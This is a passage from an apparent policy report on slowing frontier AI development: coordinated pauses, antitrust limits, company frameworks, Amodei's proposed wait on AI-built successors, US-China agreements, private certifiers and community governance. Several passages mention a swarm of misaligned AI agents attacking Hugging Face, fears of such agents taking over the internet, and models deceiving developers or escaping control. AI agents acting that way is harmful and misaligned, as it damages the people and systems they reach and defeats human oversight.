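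All four versions need a careful definition of related work. If one company's model is found to be good at designing pathogens, the others might reasonably stop training on biological data, but they would have little reason to stop work on translation. A company that has fallen behind would favour a broad definition, since a long pause would give it time to catch up, while the leader would favour a narrow one.

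The list of triggers also has to include accidents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a scheme that waited for a test result would have started too late. Something like the third step followed when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, but nobody had arranged this beforehand.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement between AI companies to hold back new models looks a lot like this kind of agreement, and Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

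A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The US Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. There is reason to be this strict, because competitors can make agreements that harm the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing with each other to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. AI companies could also use safety as cover for raising prices or keeping out a newcomer.

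Some kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk than others. Companies can usually tell each other about a dangerous flaw without discussing when they will launch their products. Each can also announce its own policy and hope that others copy it. An agreement on release dates, or on how fast to improve models, would do the most to slow the race between developers, but it is also the hardest to defend.

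The shared auditor would help somewhat, because the companies would make their promises to the auditor instead of negotiating with each other. But a court can treat a set of matching promises to one intermediary as an agreement between competitors. The government could say in advance that it wouldn't sue over a particular scheme, but customers and smaller developers still could, and in the US they can claim three times their losses. An exemption passed by Congress would be much more secure. It could cover only named safety measures, require officials to attend the meetings, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

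Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination that would do most to slow frontier AI development are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### The companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In its framework, each company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

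Each company chooses its thresholds, decides whether it has met them and can rewrite the document later. Competition has already influenced the wording. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, partly because its competitors hadn't made a matching one. Both changes are what we would expect from the game, because a company that promises to run the checks regardless of what its rivals do is agreeing to accept a payoff of 1.

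Frameworks have become less voluntary since California began requiring large developers to publish them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This lets officials enforce the frameworks, but it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because a vague framework is much harder to break than a precise one.

Companies do still delay models when no government orders them to. OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). These precautions are useful, but each company sets its own terms and decides how long they last.

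### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June Anthropic said publicly that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Alaga and Schuett's scheme includes rough rules for starting and ending a pause, and its shared auditor could help settle disputes.

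Anthropic thought that verification would be harder than it is for nuclear weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the same chips have many ordinary uses. It cited a treaty on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that countries can build verification systems, but admitted that they needed decades to develop the inspections and trust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but thought that Anthropic had still understated the barriers to control. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted the company's sincerity and told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

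A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but did not ask for a pause.

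The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google's vice president for AI safety, and Amodei. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the statement as a company. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. So many people could sign probably because the request was modest. Both people who want to stop AI development and those who only want to be able to stop it could support building the tools.

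By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should be developed. AI was improving much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

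Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators come first because they could verify whether companies were keeping any later agreement about speed.

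Elon Musk wrote in response that "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. The head of Google DeepMind also agreed that weekend, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, so a slowdown might reduce its sales.

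Washington's reaction was less clear. Parekh writes that it first called the companies' proposal a hoax. But the White House also produced an Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that sets out four layers of control but no penalty for companies that ignore it. Amodei says the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the accord doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table. It could do more if their main problem is that they lack confidence in each other, because each company would at least know what the others had been asked to do. That would still depend on evaluators who could check whether the others complied and were free to report what they found.

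### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law with five principles. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Another principle would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

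The most novel principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process of using AI models to build better ones. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and may soon be possible. He proposes a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

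During the wait, the company's researchers would keep using an older model. Anthropic, citing METR's measurements, says the length of tasks that AI models can handle has been doubling about every four months. If that rate held and progress were smooth, a company's newest model could handle tasks about 40% longer than its research model could if the wait were 60 days, and about 70% longer if it were 90 days. Evaluators would have that time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

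Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. On the same calculation, that would put its research model only about 8% behind. Safety and security teams can use the new model immediately. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model from November until January at the earliest and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

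Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, as law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the idea of a delay but wants a longer one. His model suggests that the six-week delay to pre-training will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can make up most of the lost time. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers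 every small improvement to a model.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14 days much more harshly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and that no progress happens during each wait. The policy would then delay the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He presents this calculation as generous to the policy, and Lifland's estimates suggest that it is, because older models would keep doing research while the new one waited.

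Verifying a wait would also be difficult. An evaluator would need to know when training finished and what staff and agents used the model for afterwards. Much research serves two purposes. A more efficient way of running experiments, for example, helps both the safety team and the people building the next model. The word "significantly" could also cause trouble. If a company made ten improvements of 5% each, its model would end up 63% better, although no single improvement looked significant, so the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

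A shared measure of capability would help competing developers hold to the same checks. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies could calculate it often and with little compute. It doesn't directly measure whether a model can hack a server or deceive its developer, so it would be better for deciding when checks should begin than for deciding that a model is safe.

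Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. An inspector could measure chip use without deciding what every experiment was for, but companies would then have a reason to label research as something else, such as serving customers.

### Stopping alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic should go further without waiting for anybody. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Supporters of this view call it "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

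Anthropic said in June that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group, because its pause would mainly change which company was in the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, rivals would soon catch up with a company that paused, and without new models, that company might also lose its influence over other companies' models.

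That argument is fairly good on the direct effect of stopping, but it leaves out what others would learn. Executives who doubt that any competitor would ever stop would have to reconsider if one did. In the version of the game where a company wants to run the checks if its rival does, that could be enough to change its decision. The effect might be small if rivals thought the company had stopped because it was short of money or chips. A company could test the idea with a fixed-length pause and an offer to extend it if others joined, which would set it back less than stopping for good.

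### Agreements between countries

An agreement between American companies would eventually run into competition from China. In his September essay, Amodei said that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, those projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

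Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Parekh reports that he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Slowing down by the full lead would therefore gain only half a year to a year. To get the rest, the US would have to hold China back, reach an agreement with it, or both. Amodei favours both tighter controls on chip exports and talks with Beijing on safety.

The possible agreements differ greatly in difficulty. Amodei has been most optimistic about a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he put to the UN Security Council in September, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. From the easiest to the hardest, the main options are roughly these:

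| Agreement | What each side would need to verify |
|---|---|
| A hotline for reporting AI incidents | Very little, though neither side could be sure that the other reported everything |
| A ban on AI for biological weapons | That companies' models refuse to help, and that no government laboratory secretly uses one that doesn't |
| Common safety tests | That developers test the models they actually use, and act on the results |
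| A limit on the pace of development | How much computing power goes into training and AI research, and whether hidden data centres exist |
| A full pause | That every large developer has stopped, including secret government projects |

The two countries have already taken steps towards the hotline, announced around the Chinese president's state visit in September, and Amodei praises the White House for them. A hotline wouldn't restrain anybody, but after exchanging reports for a year, officials would have some idea of how honest the other side is.

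A ban on AI bioweapons is easier to agree on because hardly any government would gain from terrorists having them. Each country could test the other's public models, but government laboratories would be harder to check. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. A ban might therefore do much to restrain companies but very little to stop a state determined to cheat.

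Limits on pace require far more intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres and work out what their chips were doing. In some ways a full pause would be simpler to inspect, since any big training run would break it, whereas under a limit inspectors would have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. But both countries would have to give up much more under a pause. In either case, inspectors would not detect it if a researcher discovered how to train the same model with half the computing power.

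Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complains that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI, and that he inflames relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't stop while China continues, but asks what kind of lead would let China dominate anyone. He argues that a better model isn't enough to build drones, which also need factories, minerals and trained soldiers. He adds that if Beijing believed the US was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects.

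The size of a safe slowdown depends on the answers to Bauschard's questions. If China could not quickly turn a six-month lead into military power, the US could safely slow down by more than its present lead. But if a lead in automated AI research grew rapidly by itself, even a short lead might matter a great deal.

Lifland instead objects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as the US could without losing the race.

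Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the US has other ways of restraining it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with it. The argument is a good defence of a 60-day wait but a much weaker defence of slowing down for several years.

The export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the US threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual agreement. Under this approach, the US would use the controls to bargain and would have to give China some relief from them in return for slowing down. If the US insisted on keeping both the controls and its lead, China might reasonably prefer the risks of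 having no agreement.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact between the two countries that would work without trust, using shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. It resembles coordinated pausing between countries, in that evidence of a particular danger would oblige both to slow down. No court could fine either country for cheating, so the penalty would have to be the end of the agreement, or restrictions on trade and chips. Both penalties would come too late if the cheating country had already gained a decisive lead, so inspections would have to detect a violation within weeks.

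### Companies that write their own rules

Many people suspect that AI companies want rules that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that held every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

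Anthropic's voluntary steps are some evidence that it is sincere. They go further than Giansiracusa expected in June, and a six-week delay matters when the next company is only a few months behind. But Anthropic calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, and they may not have cost its owners much. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the extra safety or the prospect of a law that also slowed Anthropic's rivals, or they may have expected worse news.

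Amodei's main answer to the commercial problem is what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, a reward of more than 1 for checking would make checking the better choice without any penalty. However, a reputation for being the careful company is worth less once everybody is careful. If the reward went only to a company that was safer than its rival, the game could settle with one careful company and one careless one. The race to the top probably works better for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing test results, than for giving up months of progress.

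Companies can also shape a law by choosing which parts of it to propose in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules specified preemption, which stops states from making their own laws, far more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the bodies that would carry out assessments. Under such a law, a company could gain protection from state laws immediately but wait years for the rules meant to justify that protection.

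Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz supports both points. These two provisions make regulatory capture less likely, because a company that secured a weak federal rule could still face stricter state laws or lawsuits from people it harmed. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden most start-ups.

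He would still be a poor choice to decide when his own company's waiting period should end, and his proposal would give that power to an agency. The agency would need its own evidence about each company's models, and enough money and legal authority to act when several companies said a longer wait was unnecessary.

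## Private certifiers authorised by government

An agency without the staff to examine every frontier model could leave most of that work to private organisations and examine those organisations instead. Financial auditing already works roughly this way in the US, where a listed company pays an accounting firm to check its books and a public board inspects the accounting firm. For AI, the government would decide what results it wanted and authorise several private certifiers. The certifiers would write the detailed standards and check developers against them, and each developer would choose its certifier.

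### Regulatory markets

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies have more expertise, but nobody elected them to decide questions such as how much bias in a hiring program is acceptable. In a regulatory market, governments would set the outcomes, private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them, and AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators.

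One example is a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every frontier developer, including those that publish open weights, to contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model wouldn't provide such help. The group wouldn't prescribe the tests, but it would re-examine the licensed companies often and could suspend or revoke their licences.

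A certifier could also hold licences in several countries that set different targets. A developer might then satisfy several governments through one contract, even if they never agreed on common rules.

Hadfield and Clark expect developers to compare certifiers on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because every certifier would have to achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. This should work when officials can measure the outcome, such as the accident rate of self-driving cars, but it is much harder when the outcome is avoiding rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a good certifier and a 1% chance under a bad one. After five years, the good certifier has a 99% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 95% chance. Because both records would probably be clean, officials would have to judge the certifiers' methods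 instead, which takes much of the expertise they hoped the certifiers would provide.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, drew on this proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* but made certification voluntary. His scheme has five stages:

- **Authorisation.** A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. The commission has no broad power to write AI rules itself.
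- **Certification.** Each private body publishes safety and security standards and certifies developers that meet them. Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of single models, so that oversight also covers internal models and procedures.
- **Audit.** The certifier checks each developer once a year.
- **Loss of certification.** The certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the legal protection that comes with it, if the developer breaks the standards.
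- **Loss of authorisation.** The commission regularly reviews the certifiers and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring violations. All of that certifier's clients then lose their protection.

Certified developers would be safe from lawsuits over injuries or damage that other people cause by misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI would therefore have remained liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

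Even this limited protection gives developers less reason to do more than the standard requires. A certified company that discovered a new way to misuse its model would have little financial reason to fix it before the next audit, unless ignoring it would count as gross negligence. Audits would also be a year apart, and at the rate Anthropic calculates, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow eightfold in that time. Ball suggests milder variants, such as limiting full protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

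Developers will join only if protection from lawsuits is worth more to them than certification costs. If certification costs $30 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $100 million a year in lawsuits over misuse will join. It won't join if it expects to lose only $10 million because courts rarely blame developers for misuse. So this kind of voluntary scheme depends on a credible threat of liability for developers that stay out.

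### SB 813 and the attempts to strengthen it

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. An early draft could have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Legislators later removed that protection, along with a plan for a new state commission.

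On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". These organisations must have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of control by the companies they assess. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

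No developer has to hire one of these organisations. If a developer does and is later sued, a court can consider the audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof. The organisations have no legal right to see a model. They must send the state a yearly report on their methods and funding, but it doesn't have to include their findings. The criteria refer to models "in operation", so it's unclear how far they apply to a model still in training.

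| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball's framework | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Why they would join | The law requires it | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | Reputation, and evidence to use in court |
| How government checks certifiers | Tests and audits of their results | Regular reviews of their licences | Yearly reports, and procedures that the agency has yet to write |
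| What happens to clients if a certifier loses its status | They have to find another certifier | They lose their legal protection | Nothing automatic |

The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. After the summer's incidents, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. Nobody can qualify until the criteria exist. The order also requested advice on whether to require every large frontier developer to accept designated verifiers on site, and whether verifiers should confirm that each frontier model has a working "kill switch".

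The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to put independent verification into law, but certification in California remains voluntary for now.

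Congress is considering the same approach. Fathom (2026) welcomed July's FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also rely on independent verifiers, but neither has passed.

### Today's evaluators and insurers

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a few others already do much of what a certifier would do, but only by invitation, and no government has authorised them to certify anyone. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so both companies rely partly on the same small group of people for outside checks.

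Evaluators that charge no fee can still depend on developers for resources. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR could hardly have read so many transcripts without them. A certifier that depends on such gifts can investigate only as thoroughly as the developer wants it to. A government could instead charge every covered developer a fixed fee and pay the certifiers from the pool. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the pool would receive $100 million a year.

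Certifiers also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies they would be checking and may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards.

An insurer could act as a certifier with its own money at stake. Suppose the law required each developer to have $10 billion of insurance before releasing a model, and that better testing would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that large from 1% to 0.2%. The insurer's expected yearly payout would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so it would have good reason to insist on any tests that cost less than $80 million a year, an incentive that a certifier on a fixed fee doesn't have. American nuclear operators already have to buy about $500 million of private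 insurance for each site, and they share a pool of roughly $16 billion for larger accidents.

The insurer would lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $10 billion one, so it would have little reason to pay for tests that prevented only the largest disasters. It would also have trouble spreading its risk, because one flaw in a widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

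Neither the EU's AI Act nor the California and New York frontier AI laws require developers to have insurance before releasing a model. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering businesses a safety standard, audits and insurance for their AI agents. That year, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. If insurers are reluctant to cover a faulty customer-service agent, they are unlikely to offer $10 billion of cover for a frontier model soon.

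### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

If developers can choose their certifier, they may choose the most lenient one. A reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, raised this objection and added that private certifiers, once they existed, would fight any government attempt to replace them.

Suppose a certifier makes $5 million a year in profit from each client, and its licence is worth $50 million. By relaxing its tests, it could win one more client. It gains from doing so unless the government has more than a 10% chance each year of noticing and revoking the licence. If the government only acts after a disaster, and the chance of one is 1% a year, the expected cost of being lenient is $0.5 million a year. If officials retested enough models to have a 20% chance each year of catching the certifier, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, more than the profit from the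 extra client.

Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe the securities were. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so the banks needed high ratings more than accurate ones, and they could switch agencies if they didn't like a rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it gave that rating in 2006.

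More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the ratings of company bonds as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They found that the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

Hadfield and Clark attribute the credit rating agencies' failure to protection from liability and a lack of formal government oversight. But when Congress removed one of the agencies' legal protections in 2010, they refused to let issuers use their ratings in official sales documents. Sales of some new securities stalled, and the financial regulator stopped requiring the ratings in those documents. A government that relied on two or three AI certifiers could face a similar refusal.

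Boeing's case differs because certifiers were not competing with each other. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

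An independent AI certifier would be less exposed to such pressure than an employee, but embedded evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill might feel some of it. The case also shows the danger of a government delegating work without properly supervising it. Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as grossly underfunded, and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported the problem before the crashes.

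### Safeguards against leniency

Ball's main safeguard is that if a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But if one certifier covered three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would punish all three for one company's failure, so officials would be reluctant to do it. Developers might even feel safest with the most popular certifier, however lax it was. Ball calls the rule a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so mild leniency would probably go unpunished. Limiting each certifier's market share, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, would help somewhat.

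They also expect certifiers to expose rivals that cheat. The rating agencies could see each other's ratings and had a similar motive, but their standards still fell.

SB 813 forbids certifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result of an assessment. This sensible rule doesn't stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different certifier the next year. Good evidence supports a stronger rule. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

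Assigning certifiers at random would prevent developers from choosing their own, which would remove much of the competition that is supposed to drive innovation in regulatory markets. That loss seems acceptable for tests of catastrophic risk. Certifiers could still compete for a place on the government's list by showing that they find problems others miss.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, warns that paying certifiers for each problem they find would give them too little reason to improve their methods, because developers would adapt to how hard certifiers were looking. It recommends rewarding certifiers unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

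This requires a government that can find what a certifier missed. If certifiers examined 25 models a year, a public body such as CAISI could retest five of them, chosen at random, with the same access to the developer. Retesting five is far less work than testing all 25, but it takes equally skilled people.

The market for certifiers may be too small in any case. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must face a real risk of losing them. With about five frontier developers, four certifiers would average little more than one client each, and losing that client could put a certifier out of business. Certifiers could also take on smaller developers and companies that build products on frontier models, but the government may find it simpler to hire testers itself for the few most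 dangerous models.

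## Oversight by communities and decentralised networks

A government could hire testers or authorise private certifiers without consulting the people who will live with the models. Some researchers and campaigners want to spread decision-making power much more widely, but they use words like "community" and "decentralised" for very different arrangements. In some, people affected by AI set rules for a company to follow. In others, volunteers who build an open model together set the rules for their own project. In a third kind, strangers coordinate through a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, and use software to count votes or pay rewards.

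### Affected people setting the rules

The argument for giving affected people power is mainly about legitimacy. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that if AI will change everybody's life, everybody should have a part in governing it. Under co-governance, members of the public share the authority to make decisions and set the agenda, which is more than a consultation usually offers.

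The best-known trial on a large developer's model is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment let members of the public write a "constitution", a list of principles of the kind Anthropic partly trained its models on at the time. The model judged possible answers against the principles, and training favoured the answers that fitted them better.

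The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, fewer than 40 each on average, so a typical participant saw only a small share of the statements. Software then grouped people with similar opinions, and the organisers kept statements that did well in every group. This stopped a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it left out most of the questions people disagreed on.

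Anthropic merged similar statements from the public, reworded them as principles and trained a model on them. About half of the content of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to combine blockchains and AI, notes that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles.

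The participants could not check how Anthropic had reworded their statements or trained the model, and Anthropic was free to ignore the outcome. The company did, however, later add a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Allen and colleagues find that AI companies have explored such methods but have not meaningfully adopted them, and they see little incentive for the companies to give up control.

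A law could make the public's answer binding. In India, the government needs the consent of 80% of affected families before it acquires land for a private company's project, as Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*. If a project affects 100 families, 21 can stop it. But this rule depends on officials being able to list the affected families, and nobody can list everyone a frontier model will affect. A veto would work better for a single local use of AI, such as a school district's plan to grade essays with it.

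Local people can also foresee harms that a developer would miss. *Governing AI Proactively* (Katzman, 2025) describes workshops with members of Detroit's food-sovereignty movement, which seeks local control over food. Participants discussed several scenarios, including composting robots and a dashboard that would let the city track data about food. They kept asking who would make the decisions, and they worried that such systems would reduce farmers' autonomy or repress cultural farming practices. Testing whether a robot could turn compost safely would not have revealed either concern.

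The participants favoured cooperatives, in which members hold the power instead of investors, partly because legal regulation alone had often failed Detroit's Black community. A cooperative could set conditions before buying a robot and stop using it if the supplier broke them. The cooperative would have much less influence over the company that trained the robot's model.

Cooperatives also have to decide who counts as a member. Katzman plans to study AI at Mondragón, a Spanish network of 92 cooperatives and one of the world's largest worker-owned businesses. It has more than 70,000 workers but only 35,000 member-owners, so many of the people whose jobs AI might change may have no vote.

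### Builders governing their own project

People who build a model together can inspect it far more closely than a public assembly can. In BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, more than 1,000 volunteers worked on a language model called BLOOM. The French government provided roughly €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

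Anyone with relevant skills could apply to join. Members divided into working groups and settled most questions through discussion. They also wrote an ethical charter that committed the project to values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. The charter had no legal force, so a group that included lawyers wrote a licence for the model.

The licence lets people download, use and modify BLOOM, but forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice, spreading false information to harm someone, or predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions.

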